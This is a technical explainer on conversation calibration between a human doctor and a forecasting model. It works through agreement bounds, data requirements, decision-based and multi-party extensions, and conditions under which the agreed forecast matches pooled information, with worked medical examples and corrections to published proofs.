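The argument holds even if the model's messages are random or chosen to mislead the doctor, because she conditions on them. But she has to know how the model produces them. If she thinks its 0.4 is noise when it reflects laboratory results, her posterior is wrong, and redrawing the outcome from that posterior changes the statistics. The proof also assumes the outcome is settled before the conversation starts, so it does not cover cases where the doctor's treatment depends on the model's messages.

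Distance to calibration is technically difficult to bound for a Bayesian because she may never announce the same number twice, so her errors can't average out over days with identical forecasts. The proof handles this by sorting her own forecasts into m buckets. Treating all forecasts in a bucket as equal adds at most T/m, and chance errors add a term of order m√T. The two balance when m is about T^(1/4), for a total of order T^(3/4). Over 10,000 days that is about 1,000, ignoring constants, compared with about 100 for Converse.

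A perfect reasoner should do at least as well as a method that never looks at the patient again, so the gap probably comes from the proof, which allows every bucket the chance error of a full T days. Dividing the days among the buckets, as in Hart's argument, should reduce the total to order T^(2/3).

### Can people meet it?

Conversation calibration does not require a common prior or perfect Bayesian rationality. In lecture slides, Roth (2025) calls such rationality unrealistic for a human and intractable for a model.

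Collina and colleagues also prefer conversation calibration to the usual psychological alternatives. Most models of how people reason are incompatible with Bayesian reasoning, and theorists have no firm grounds for choosing among them. Ideal reasoners satisfy conversation calibration, as do many imperfect ones, and a person could even satisfy it by running Converse.

Another advantage of conversation calibration is that a hospital could test it. Detecting a bias of ten percentage points in a single case takes roughly 100 days. If each party has ten possible forecast values, there are 100 cases per round, so fully testing one round takes on the order of 10,000 conversations that reach it. Few doctors will ever have that many, so few will get enough feedback to correct themselves.

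Experiments on how people respond to AI advice give some reason to doubt even the weaker assumption. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents judged 160 photographs each. For each one, they stated the probability that the person shown was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely over" or "more likely under", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs before and after the advice.

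Participants changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a confident opinion, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. On average, the advice "over 21" had no detectable effect on participants who already put the probability above about 0.62. These patterns appeared whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. Two non-Bayesian rules fitted the patterns better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did.

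Participants who kept their initial prediction after the AI agreed may well have violated conversation calibration. If a participant's 0.7 was calibrated before the advice, and the advice carried information the participant lacked, then more than 70 percent of the people in the photographs where the AI agreed were over 21, so a final answer of 0.7 was too low. But the initial 0.7 may have been overconfident, in which case keeping it could have been about right. Data on how participants changed their predictions can't show which is true without the outcomes. The exchange was also much simpler than a conversation, since the AI gave only one piece of advice, with no probability attached.

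Kovach and colleagues also cite Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight relative to their own opinions. This is a more direct problem, because a doctor who underweights the model's forecasts will, on average, forecast too low right after the model gives a high forecast and too high right after it gives a low one.

People's calibration may also depend on the AI system they work with. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 participants judged the probability that images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. They first practised with feedback and then saw predictions from an AI system. One group saw its original probabilities, which were overly conservative, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only categories. In a final phase, everyone made judgments without feedback. It was the miscalibrated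 AI that improved people's calibration. The final phase tested what people had learned, not how they respond during an exchange, but the result is awkward for a theory that assumes both sides are calibrated, because recalibrating the AI could make its human partner's calibration worse.

The easiest way for a doctor to meet the condition is to repeat the model's opening forecasts, provided they are calibrated. Suppose the model predicts a 0.4 chance of sepsis on each of 100 days, and 40 of the patients develop it. If the doctor also says 0.4 every day, she meets the condition, and every conversation ends in round 2 without using what she learned from examining the patient.

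## Why conversation-calibrated parties soon agree

If the doctor repeats the model's forecast, the conversation ends at once. The harder case is when they keep disagreeing. Collina and colleagues show that when both parties are conversation calibrated, every round of widespread disagreement lowers the squared error of the forecasts. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so widespread disagreement cannot continue for long.

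### The effect of one reply

In the previous section's example, the model opens with a prediction of 0.4 on each of 100 days, and 40 of the patients develop sepsis. The doctor replies with 0.2 for half of the patients and 0.6 for the other half.

| Doctor's reply | Days | Cases of sepsis | Squared error of the model's 0.4 | Squared error of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
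| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

The average squared error per day falls from 0.24 to 0.20. The drop of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, which is exactly how far every reply is from the forecast it answers.

The two numbers match because of the identity in the first section, since within each row the reply equals the average outcome and the model's forecast is a constant. The same holds for every pair of forecasts in every round. If the replies in round k are perfectly calibrated given the forecasts in round k − 1, then

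average squared error in round k − 1 − average squared error in round k = average of (reply − forecast it answers)²

Aaronson's proof contains the same equation, but with expectations under a shared prior where this one has averages over recorded days.

The improvement holds only on average. For 30 of the 100 patients, the doctor's reply was further from the outcome than the model's forecast. These were the 10 patients with sepsis to whom she gave a 0.2 probability of having it, and the 20 without sepsis to whom she gave 0.6.

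The equation compares both forecasts with the actual outcome, so it still holds if the conversation led the doctor to start a treatment that changed that outcome.

### Counting the rounds

Conversations end at different times, so to compare rounds, we use each conversation's last forecast for all later rounds. The average squared error in round k then covers all T days, and finished conversations don't affect how it changes from one round to the next.

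A conversation continues past round k only if the forecasts in rounds k − 1 and k are more than ε apart. Suppose this happens on more than a fraction δ of the days. Those days alone contribute more than ε²δ to the average squared change, so the round lowers the average squared error by more than ε²δ. The error is at most 1 to begin with, so fewer than 1/(ε²δ) rounds can do this. After about

K = 1/(ε²δ)

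rounds, at most a fraction δ of the conversations are still going. A strict count adds one round, because K forecasts allow only K − 1 comparisons. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1,000 rounds, however many facts each party knows.

The dependence on ε is close to the best possible. In Aaronson's example with two rows of coins, two Bayesians keep disagreeing for about 1/ε² messages, up to a logarithmic factor. The example applies here because Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation calibrated.

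The count allows for an initial average squared error of 1, which would require an opening forecast that is certain and wrong every day. From round 2 onwards the error is at most ¼, because on the days when a calibrated party forecasts v, the outcomes average v and the squared error averages at most v(1 − v). Starting the count from ¼ lowers the limit for ε = δ = 0.1 from about 1,000 rounds to about 250.

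The factor 1/δ is also larger than necessary. When only a tenth of the conversations are still going, a round removes less squared error, but those conversations also have at most a tenth as much squared error to remove. We can therefore restart the argument at any round. Of the conversations that reach that round, at most half can last another 2/ε² rounds. If more than half did, each of those rounds would remove more than ε²/2 of squared error per conversation, for a total above the maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the number of unfinished conversations so at least halves every 200 rounds. Seven halvings bring it below 1 percent of the original number, so δ = 0.01 requires about 1,400 rounds, not 10,000. Collina and colleagues use the simpler count with 1/δ.

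### Adding the calibration errors

Real forecasts fall short of the ideal in two ways: the buckets have some width g, and the replies in each bucket have some distance to calibration. Let D be the sum of these distances over all the buckets in one round. Moving a forecast by x changes its squared error by at most 2x, and this is enough to bound the effect of both errors:

1. Replace each forecast received with the midpoint of its bucket. It moves by at most g/2, so the average squared error changes by at most g.
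2. Replace the replies with the nearest ones that are perfectly calibrated in every bucket. They move by D in total, so the average squared error changes by at most 2D/T.
3. Apply the ideal equation to the replacements. Their average squared error falls by exactly the average squared gap between them.
4. Go back to the real forecasts. On each day, the gap changes by at most g/2 plus the distance the reply moved, so the average squared gap changes by at most g + 2D/T.

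A round therefore lowers the average squared error by at least the average squared change in forecast minus β, where

β = 2g + 4D/T

If more than a fraction δ of the conversations continue past a round, that round removes more than ε²δ − β. As before, the total cannot exceed 1, so as long as β is smaller than ε²δ,

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β)

with one more round on a strict count. Once β is at most half of ε²δ, the limit is 2/(ε²δ), twice the simple count for the ideal case.

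The sign must be minus, because worse calibration cannot lower the limit. The last lines of Collina and colleagues' printed proof for single forecasts mistakenly have a plus sign. Their theorem has the minus sign, as do the lines that bound the number of rounds in their proof for vector forecasts.

Their β also has larger constants. If both parties use buckets of width g and have the same error function f, it is

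β = 6g + 6f(gT)/(gT)

The fraction in the second term is the distance to calibration per day in a bucket that holds gT days, an equal share of the total. An even split is the worst case for a function like √n, which grows more slowly as n increases.

### How many days it takes

The limit of 2/(ε²δ) rounds applies once β is at most ε²δ/2, and it takes many days for β to become that small. The buckets can be no wider than about ε²δ, so at least about 1/(ε²δ) buckets are needed. With an error function of √n, the distance per day in a bucket of n days is 1/√n, so each bucket needs about 1/(ε²δ)² days to bring this distance down to ε²δ. Multiplying the number of buckets by the days each one needs gives a total of order 1/(ε⁶δ³) days.

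Collina and colleagues set the bucket width to T^(−1/3) and the error function to √n. Their β is then 12T^(−1/3), and the condition becomes

T ≥ (24/(ε²δ))³

| Tolerance ε | Exception rate δ | Rounds, 2/(ε²δ) | Days required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 8.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 250 | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 74 | 7.0 × 10⁸ |

For ε = δ = 0.1, the proof uses 24,000 buckets with an average of 576 million days in each, or about 13.8 trillion days in total. Each day is one conversation, so a service that held a billion conversations every day would need about 38 years to reach that total.

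For a hospital with a million patients, β is 0.12, so the theorem gives no limit unless ε²δ exceeds 0.12. That requires something like ε = δ = 0.5, a tolerance at which forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 count as agreement.

The constant 24 was derived using an error function of √n. Almost-One-Step-Ahead guarantees about 2√n, which raises the constant to 36, but the smaller β derived above lowers it to 20. For ε = δ = 0.1, the requirement is then 8 × 10¹² days, which is still impractical.

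A better forecaster would not change the order of growth either. Ji and Gu proved a lower bound that prevents the exponent of 3 in this argument from being reduced when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

### What the figures mean in practice

The required number of days depends heavily on the assumption that an adversary chooses the outcomes, and patients are not adversaries. When outcomes are independent tosses of a fair coin, a forecaster can keep the distance to calibration down to a power of log T. If the outcomes in every bucket were that benign, each bucket would need only about 1/(ε²δ) days, and the total would fall to order 1/(ε²δ)², up to logarithmic factors. For ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million days instead of a billion.

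In a more realistic setting, between the coin and the adversary, patients come from one fixed but unknown distribution. *Collaborative Prediction* gives a simpler method for this setting, in which the parties first train on a sample of past cases and then converse about new ones.

The limit on rounds is pessimistic for a different reason. It allows the squared error to fall from 1 to 0, but real conversations have much less room for improvement. Suppose the patients come from a fixed distribution, the model's opening forecasts have an average squared error of 0.24, and the best forecast from both parties' combined information would have an error of 0.15. In the long run, exchanging forecasts can't bring the error below 0.15, so the conversations can reduce it by at most 0.09. With perfect calibration and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is then about 90 rounds instead of 1,000.

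Even the figure of 90 rounds assumes that each round removes as little squared error as possible. For that, exactly a tenth of the conversations would have to remain unfinished in every round, with forecasts that always differ by just over 0.1. If half of the conversations were still going and their forecasts typically changed by 0.2, each round would remove 0.02, and the parties could continue for only four rounds. How long parties talk therefore depends mostly on how much they can learn from each other. The theorem is stated without that quantity so that it covers every case.

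So I would not use these figures to plan a system. A hospital that wants to know how long its conversations last would learn more by recording a few hundred of them. The figures are more useful for seeing how the limits scale. Halving the tolerance multiplies the limit on rounds by 4 and the required number of days by 64. Doubling the number of laboratory tests the model uses changes neither, whereas the older limit of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis grows with the number of possible states.

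The number of days the theorem requires is also sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Two badly calibrated parties can agree in round 2 every day if the doctor always defers to the other party. The theorem is useful because it rules out endless disagreement between parties who pass the calibration test.

### Longer conversations bring larger improvements

The same argument shows that long conversations are not wasted. If more than a fraction δ of the conversations continue past round k, then

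average squared error in round k ≤ average squared error of the opening forecasts − (k − 1)(ε²δ − β)

For perfectly calibrated parties, the total improvement equals the sum of the average squared changes in the forecasts from each round to the next. Anyone can therefore calculate it from the forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

This gives a quick check on whether a set of conversations is plausible. In the first section's example, from the tutorial by Collina and colleagues, the forecasts were 10, 95, 35, 68 and 65 percent. The squared changes are about 0.72, 0.36, 0.11 and 0.001, which add up to 1.19. If every conversation looked like this, the average squared error would have to fall by 1.19, which is impossible because that error is never more than 1. Perfectly calibrated parties could occasionally have such a conversation, but most of their conversations would need smaller changes.

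The tutorial sums up the accuracy guarantee as "Collaboration does no harm", which is true only with some qualifications.

Both parties have to be calibrated, since either could otherwise undo the other's improvements.

The guarantee also weakens once few conversations remain. Each round can then add a little error through β without removing much through disagreement, and these errors could add up over many rounds. A hospital can avoid the problem by ending every conversation after K rounds and using the latest forecast. The average squared error in round K includes the unfinished conversations, so the accuracy guarantee covers this policy too.

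The most important qualification is that the final forecast can be less accurate than what the doctor would have said on her own. The guarantee compares it only with the model's opening forecast and the doctor's first reply, which she gives after hearing the model. In the 100-day example, suppose her unaided forecasts would have been 0.2 and 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.20. If she repeats the model's 0.4 instead, she still passes the test, but the error rises to 0.24. *Collaborative Prediction* gives a stricter condition, low conversation swap regret, which prevents this if the rules it compares her replies with include her unaided way of forecasting.

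### From many days to a single conversation

The results so far concern fractions of a long series of days. Collina and colleagues use a thought experiment to extend them to a single conversation, the setting of the older Bayesian theorems.

Suppose a Bayesian doctor and a Bayesian model share a correct prior and are about to discuss one patient. Imagine that this patient is the first in a long series they would discuss, each drawn independently from the same prior. As the previous section explained, Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation calibrated, with an error that grows more slowly than the number of days. We can therefore make β as small as we like by making the imagined series long enough and narrowing the buckets slowly as it grows. The theorem then implies that at most a fraction δ of the imagined conversations last longer than the limit.

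The last step depends on these two parties having nothing to learn from earlier patients. They already know the prior, and the patients are independent, so the length of each conversation depends only on that day's patient. Every conversation is therefore equally likely to be long. If at most a fraction δ of them are long on average, the probability that the first one is long is at most δ, even if the parties never hold the others.

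Collina and colleagues give the resulting limit as 3/(ε²δ) rounds, which grows at the same rate as Aaronson's 1/(ε²δ). The 3 comes from dividing δ equally among three possible failures: the doctor's forecasts are badly calibrated over the imagined series, the model's are, or the conversation is long even though both are well calibrated. Bad calibration becomes less and less likely as the series grows, so nearly all of δ can be assigned to the third failure. The limit should then fall to Aaronson's figure, apart from the extra round in the strict count.

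This result can be proved without the imagined series. A Bayesian's forecast is the expected outcome given that forecast and the one before it, so the equation for a single reply holds exactly, with expectations in place of averages over days. But the imagined series can also turn other theorems about recorded days into theorems about one conversation. *Collaborative Prediction* uses it to turn a bound on the average squared error over the series into a bound on the expected squared error of the first conversation.

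The step does not work for parties who learn from the record. Two copies of Converse, the method from the previous section, start with no past outcomes, so their first conversations can be very different from those they have after a million patients and may well be among the exceptions. For such parties, the theorem limits how many conversations run long but does not give the probability that the conversation about a particular patient will.

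### Exceptional days and incentives

The theorem gives no limit for the remaining fraction δ of the days. With δ = 0.1 and a million patients, there could be 100,000 exceptions. These could all be patients with the same rare condition, for whom the doctor and the model never agree.

Calibration is little help with these cases because the few days that reach a late round are split among many buckets, and each bucket may hold only a handful. In the previous section, worthless replies passed the test on 100 days, so passing it on five or ten is almost no evidence that replies are useful. A hospital cannot tell in advance which conversations will be exceptions, but it can recognise them by their length and send those patients to a second doctor.

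The theorem also assumes that the parties are honest. Collina and colleagues compare their protocol with debates between language models and note that both approaches assume good faith. A doctor who fears blame for a missed case may want the agreed risk to be high. If she overstates the risk in her replies, she stops being calibrated and the limit no longer applies, but the theory includes no incentive for her to be honest.

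A party can be calibrated without sharing what it knows. If the doctor is calibrated, a model that only repeats her forecasts will agree with her quickly and have a perfect calibration record, and its developer could truthfully advertise both.

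## Vector forecasts, recommended actions and more than two parties

A doctor usually needs to know more than the chance of sepsis. She may also care about the patient's kidneys and blood pressure, she has to choose a treatment, and a surgeon may have to agree to it. Collina and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts of several quantities, to recommended actions, and to conversations among more than two parties. Each proof again relies on a quantity that improves in every round of widespread disagreement and cannot improve forever.

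### Several outcomes at once

Suppose the two parties forecast d outcomes for each patient, so each message is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. They agree when their latest lists differ by less than ε in every position.

Testing whole lists for calibration would be impractical, because ten forecast values and five outcomes give 100,000 possible lists and 10 billion pairs of consecutive lists. Collina and colleagues therefore test each outcome separately. For example, the doctor's kidney forecasts must be calibrated given the model's last kidney forecast, but the test ignores the model's last sepsis forecast. This leaves 100 pairs for each outcome, or 500 in all, and Converse can enforce the condition by running separate copies for each outcome.

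The quantity to track is now the squared error summed over all the outcomes. It can start as high as d, and for perfectly calibrated parties each round of widespread disagreement lowers it by more than ε²δ per day. After about

K = d/(ε²δ)

rounds, at most a fraction δ of the conversations are still going.

Each unfinished conversation contributes its full ε² to the fall in squared error summed over all outcomes, even if the parties disagree about only one outcome per patient, and not always the same one. Suppose there are ten outcomes, 100 of 1,000 conversations are unfinished, and each outcome is the cause of ten of them. The squared error for any single outcome then falls by only about 10ε², but all ten errors fall in the same round, by about 100ε² in total. Counting the fall for only one outcome would make progress seem ten times slower and wrongly give d². The outcomes on which the parties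 agree cannot cancel this gain, because a calibrated reply never raises the total squared error for any outcome.

The remaining factor of d also disappears if exactly one of the d outcomes occurs each day, as with competing diagnoses. When a calibrated party assigns probability v to a diagnosis, its squared error for that diagnosis averages v(1 − v), which is at most v. Averaged over all days, this error is at most the diagnosis's frequency, and the frequencies of all the diagnoses add up to 1. From round 2 onwards, the total squared error is therefore at most 1, regardless of the number of diagnoses.

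With imperfect calibration, the errors for the d outcomes add up too. The limit becomes 2d/(ε²δ) rounds, and the required number of days grows with the cube of d. For three outcomes and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 6,000 rounds and the requirement is about 370 trillion days, 27 times as many as for one outcome.

### Calibrated forecasts that lead to the wrong treatment

Testing each outcome separately has another drawback. Suppose a patient may have infection A, infection B, both or neither, and the doctor can treat only one, so she treats the one with the higher forecast.

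| Patients | Forecast for A | Actual rate of A | Forecast for B | Actual rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, since half of all patients have infection A. But the doctor treats A in the first half, where B is more common, and B in the second half, where A is more common. She treats the right infection in 45 percent of cases, and would have done so in 55 percent if she had always chosen the other treatment.

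*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by grouping days by the action that the whole forecast favours. On the days when the forecasts favour treating A, the average forecast for each infection must match its actual rate. The forecasts in the table fail this test because they put A at 0.5 on days when its rate is 0.3. There are only as many groups as actions, however many outcomes the forecast covers.

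### Exchanging recommended actions

Collina and colleagues use the same idea for conversations in which nobody states a probability. Each party privately forecasts the outcomes and names only the action that is best according to its forecast.

Collina and colleagues use three options in their tutorial: no intervention, antibiotics and surgery. Suppose a patient has a viral infection, a bacterial infection or an abscess, and tests later reveal which. The value of each action, called its utility, is as follows (the numbers are made up).

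| Action | Virus | Bacteria | Abscess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Antibiotics | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Surgery | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The model gives the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.83 and antibiotics 0.75, so the model outputs "wait". The doctor's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which give antibiotics an expected utility of 0.80 and waiting 0.48, so she replies "antibiotics".

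The parties agree when each one's forecast puts the other's action at most ε below its own. With ε = 0.1, the model's forecast meets this condition because it puts antibiotics 0.08 below waiting. The doctor rates waiting 0.32 below antibiotics, so the conversation continues.

Two parties can agree on an action even when their forecasts differ widely. If a doctor puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 60 percent and a model puts it at 95 percent, both would recommend antibiotics and the conversation would end, possibly before they had exchanged everything useful.

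The theorem requires decision-conversation calibration. For every round, every pair of actions a and a′, and every outcome i,

Σ (forecast for i − actual value of i) = 0, summed over the days when the party receives a and replies a′

Suppose the model recommends waiting on 100 days, and the doctor replies "antibiotics" on 40 of them. If her forecasts on those 40 days average 0.3 for a virus, 0.6 for a bacterial infection and 0.1 for an abscess, then 12 of the patients must have a virus, 24 a bacterial infection and 4 an abscess. Her forecasts for individual patients can be far off as long as these totals are right.

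### Why the limit no longer depends on d

Progress is now measured by the utility of the recommended actions, which must improve. Squared error is no longer suitable because the condition guarantees only that forecasts are accurate on average within a group, so a reply can come from a forecast with a higher squared error than the one before it.

Expected utility is a weighted sum of the forecast probabilities, so if the doctor's forecasts are right on average over a group of days, her estimates of each action's value are also right on average over those days. If she rates antibiotics 0.32 above waiting on those days, antibiotics do better by 0.32 on average. Suppose the model then uses its laboratory data to pick five of the doctor's 40 patients for surgery, four with an abscess and one with a virus, and accepts antibiotics for the rest.

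| Round | Action received | Reply | Days | Total utility of action received | Total utility of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait | Antibiotics | 40 | 19.2 | 32.0 |
| 3 | Antibiotics | Surgery | 5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Each reply that rejects the previous action gains more than ε. If more than a fraction δ of the conversations continue past a round, that round raises the average utility by more than εδ. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so this can happen fewer than 1/(εδ) times. The opening message answers nothing, which adds one round:

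K = 1/(εδ) + 1

For ε = δ = 0.1, at most a tenth of the conversations last longer than 101 rounds. The number of possible diagnoses does not affect this bound, because utility never exceeds 1 however many there are. The number of treatments does not affect it either.

The limit has ε where the earlier ones had ε² because the tolerance and the measure of progress are now in the same units. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error, while an action that is worse by 0.1 lowers utility by 0.1. So the limits of 101 rounds here and 1,000 rounds for a single forecast apply to different tasks.

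The printed proof needs two repairs. It assumes a gain of ε whenever a conversation continues, which is correct only if the party replying objects. Under the definition of agreement above, a conversation can also continue because only the earlier speaker objects to the reply. The limit holds under a simpler rule that ends the conversation as soon as the party replying finds the action it received acceptable. The theorem also gives a limit of 1/(2εδ) + 1 for perfect calibration, but the extra factor of 2 comes from counting the gain from each pair of rounds twice. Without the double counting, the limit is 1/(εδ) + 1, as given here, and it rises to 2/(εδ) + 1 if calibration errors cancel half of each round's gain.

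Bayesians with a correct prior also meet the new condition. By the thought experiment from the previous section, a single conversation between them therefore needs at most about 1/(εδ) messages, with probability 1 − δ. Aaronson's theorem covered only the exchange of a single expectation.

The doctor never states her forecasts, so a hospital cannot test the condition directly, but it can test the consequence that the proof relies on. On days when the model recommended waiting and the doctor answered "antibiotics", antibiotics should have done better on average than waiting would have, by more than ε if she rejected waiting every time. The test requires a utility for each action and diagnosis, and a diagnosis that the treatment does not obscure.

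### How a model can meet the condition

Converse groups days by the doctor's last forecast, which is available before the model replies. With recommended actions, the group also depends on the model's reply, so the model cannot pick the right copy of a forecasting method before it replies. Collina and colleagues instead run UnbiasedPrediction, an algorithm by Noarov and colleagues, with one copy for each round.

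The algorithm keeps two running totals for each outcome and each pair of actions, one for forecasts that were too high and one for forecasts that were too low. With three diagnoses and nine pairs, that makes 54 totals. The tutorial compares the method to playing against a bettor who wants the forecaster to fail. Each day has three steps:

1. The bettor spreads a stake over the totals, with more on those that have grown the most.
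2. The forecaster, who knows the stakes, draws a forecast at random from a distribution chosen so that the bettor's expected winnings are practically zero, whatever the outcome.
3. The outcome arrives, and each total changes by today's error if today's pair of actions matches.

To illustrate step 2, suppose the only outcome is an infection, and the model says "treat" if its forecast is at least 0.5 and "wait" otherwise. The doctor has just said "wait". On past days when the doctor said this, the model's forecasts were too low when it replied "wait" and too high when it replied "treat". The bettor therefore puts 60 percent of the stake on the forecast being too low again if the model replies "wait", and 40 percent on it being too high again if the model replies "treat".

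With probability 0.4 the forecaster announces "wait" and a forecast just under 0.5, and with probability 0.6 it announces "treat" and a forecast of 0.5. If the patient has the infection, the bettor wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 after "wait" and loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 after "treat", so the expected result is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. If the patient has no infection, the signs reverse and the expected result is again zero. This is the same kind of hedge as in Foster's rule, with two actions in place of two neighbouring forecasts.

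Such a distribution always exists, by the minimax argument in Hart's proof. Hart's game covers all T days at once, but here the forecaster solves a new, small game each day. The forecasts that favour a given action form a convex set (a region without gaps or dents), so a computer can quickly find the best candidate forecast for each action and then the right probabilities for mixing them.

The bettor's method is guaranteed to win almost as much as staking everything on the worst total from the start. Since the bettor wins practically nothing, the worst total must be small. Noarov and colleagues show that the expected error on a group of n days is of order √n, up to a logarithmic factor that includes the number of groups. A hospital could therefore add many more groups, such as patients over 65, with little loss of accuracy, though computing time would grow faster than the error. *Dynamic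 Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) uses the same algorithm for another sequential prediction problem.

### How many days actions require

The number of outcomes and actions returns in the number of days the theorem needs. Collina and colleagues state it as order

L²d³|A|⁵/(ε²δ²)

where |A| is the number of actions and L measures how strongly utility depends on the forecast (at most 1 in the treatment example). Their derivation actually gives d²|A|⁴ times logarithms, which they round up.

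Even the fourth power seems avoidable. The proof allows each of the |A|² pairs of actions an error of order √T, as if every pair occurred on all T days, but the T days are divided among the pairs. The finer bound of Noarov and colleagues lowers the total error over all pairs from |A|²√T to about |A|√T, which reduces the fourth power to a square.

Here are the figures for three diagnoses, L = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, without constants and logarithms:

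| Treatments | As stated, d³\|A\|⁵ | As derived, d²\|A\|⁴ | With the finer bound, d²\|A\|² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 million | 7.3 million | 0.8 million |
| 10 | 27 billion | 900 million | 9 million |

The same rough calculation gives a billion days for exchanging a single forecast. For a short list of treatments, exchanging recommended actions therefore needs much less data, and a large hospital system might have enough.

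### More than two parties

Suppose a model, a doctor and a surgeon take turns forecasting the same risk. With n parties, the obvious requirement is that each party's forecasts be calibrated given the latest forecasts of all the others together. With ten forecast values and six parties, that would create a million combinations of forecasts for every round.

Collina and colleagues need far less. They single out one party, say the model, and end the conversation when everyone else's latest forecast is within ε/2 of the model's, so any two of the others are within ε of each other. The model must be calibrated given the doctor's last forecast, and also given the surgeon's, but it need not be calibrated given both together. The doctor and the surgeon need only be calibrated given the model's last forecast. With six parties, the model must be calibrated on five sets of 100 pairs, or 500 in all.

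This arrangement leaves most of the work to the software. The model cannot use Converse, because each day now belongs to several groups at once, one for the doctor's last forecast and one for the surgeon's. UnbiasedPrediction can handle overlapping groups.

The stated limit is

K = 2n/(ε²δ)

messages in total, which would mean that each party speaks at most 2/(ε²δ) times, however many others take part. For three parties and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 6,000 messages.

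I don't think the printed proof establishes this. In every unfinished conversation, at least one party must differ from the model by more than ε/2, but it may be the doctor for one patient and the surgeon for another. This guarantees only that some single party differs by that much on about δ/n of the days, so the guaranteed drop in the model's squared error is only about ε²δ/(4n). That drop also takes a full cycle of n messages, but the proof counts it once per message. Correcting the count gives about 4n²/(ε²δ) messages, or 36,000 in the example.

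With several outcomes, each outcome had its own squared error, so the gains could be added up. Here the doctor's and the surgeon's corrections both improve the same forecast, and they may contain the same information. The argument guarantees only that the model's next forecast is at least as good as each of theirs, not that it combines both improvements. A better proof might still give a limit proportional to n.

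For n parties, the theorem requires on the order of n⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶) days, again up to logarithmic factors, which is even less practical than the requirement for two parties. Going from three parties to six multiplies the number of days by 64.

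## When the agreed forecast is as good as pooled information

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the two coins, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Alice forecasts ½, because Bob's coin is as likely to match hers as not. Bob forecasts ½ for the same reason, so they agree after two messages without having learned anything. Their squared error is 0.25 per day, and it would be zero if they showed each other their coins.

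Alice and Bob are perfect Bayesians with a common prior. They are also conversation calibrated, since the outcome is 1 on half of the days when both say ½. So none of the conditions in the earlier sections rules out this failure. A similar problem arises in blood transfusion, where the risk of a reaction depends mainly on whether the donor's and the patient's blood types are compatible, and someone who knows only one type can predict little.

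### Substitutable signals

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that such a false consensus cannot occur if the parties' observations are independent given the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck call such observations substitutes. The coins don't meet this condition, because if the outcome is 1 and Alice has heads, Bob must have tails.

Suppose instead that the prior odds of sepsis are even, and that the doctor's and the model's observations each multiply the odds by 4. The model first forecasts 0.8. The doctor then raises the odds to 16 to 1 and forecasts 0.94. The model can compute the strength of her evidence from her forecast, so one exchange of exact forecasts pools all their information.

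Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem also covers vaguer messages, such as "high" and "low". It measures information about the outcome in bits. Substitutes together never carry more bits than the sum of what each carries alone, unlike the two coins, which carry 0 bits each but 1 bit together. They remain substitutes whatever the parties have already told each other. So if each of n parties has at most ε bits left to add, their remaining observations together add at most nε bits. Parties who announce exact forecasts reach that point after speaking at most 2/ε times each.

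A doctor and a diagnostic model will rarely meet this condition exactly. Severe sepsis affects both the blood tests and the patient's appearance, so the two are related even among patients who all have sepsis.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, define substitutes by diminishing returns. Learning Alice's observation must reduce the expected squared error no more when Bob's is already known than when it isn't. The coins fail this test too. Seeing Alice's coin reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0 for someone who knows Bob's, but not at all for someone who doesn't.

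The inequality must also hold after any conversation has narrowed down the possible observations on each side. Under this condition, if a quarter of the expected squared gap between the two forecasts is at most ε, then each forecast's expected squared distance from the pooled forecast is at most

10ε^(1/3)

The proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. If the two forecasts are nearly equal, Bob can usually guess which interval contains Alice's, so he would learn little from being told. Someone who knew only that interval would also gain little from seeing Alice's observation, because her forecast can vary only within the interval. By diminishing returns, Bob would gain no more than that person, so he has almost nothing left to learn from Alice.

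The bound is weak in practice. Any Bayesian forecast of a yes-or-no outcome has an average squared distance of at most ¼, so the theorem adds nothing until 10ε^(1/3) is below ¼. This requires forecasts that are typically within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

If the inequality fails by at most δ on average, the theorem still holds with δ added to the bound. In the coin example, δ is ¼ and the forecasts agree exactly, so the bound is ¼, which equals the actual squared distance between the agreed forecast and the pooled forecast.

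### Conversation swap regret

Both theorems need a common prior with a special structure. *Collaborative Prediction* drops the prior and allows an adversary to choose the outcomes. The target is instead for the parties to do as well as the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both parties' facts, such as all weighted sums of the laboratory results and the examination findings.

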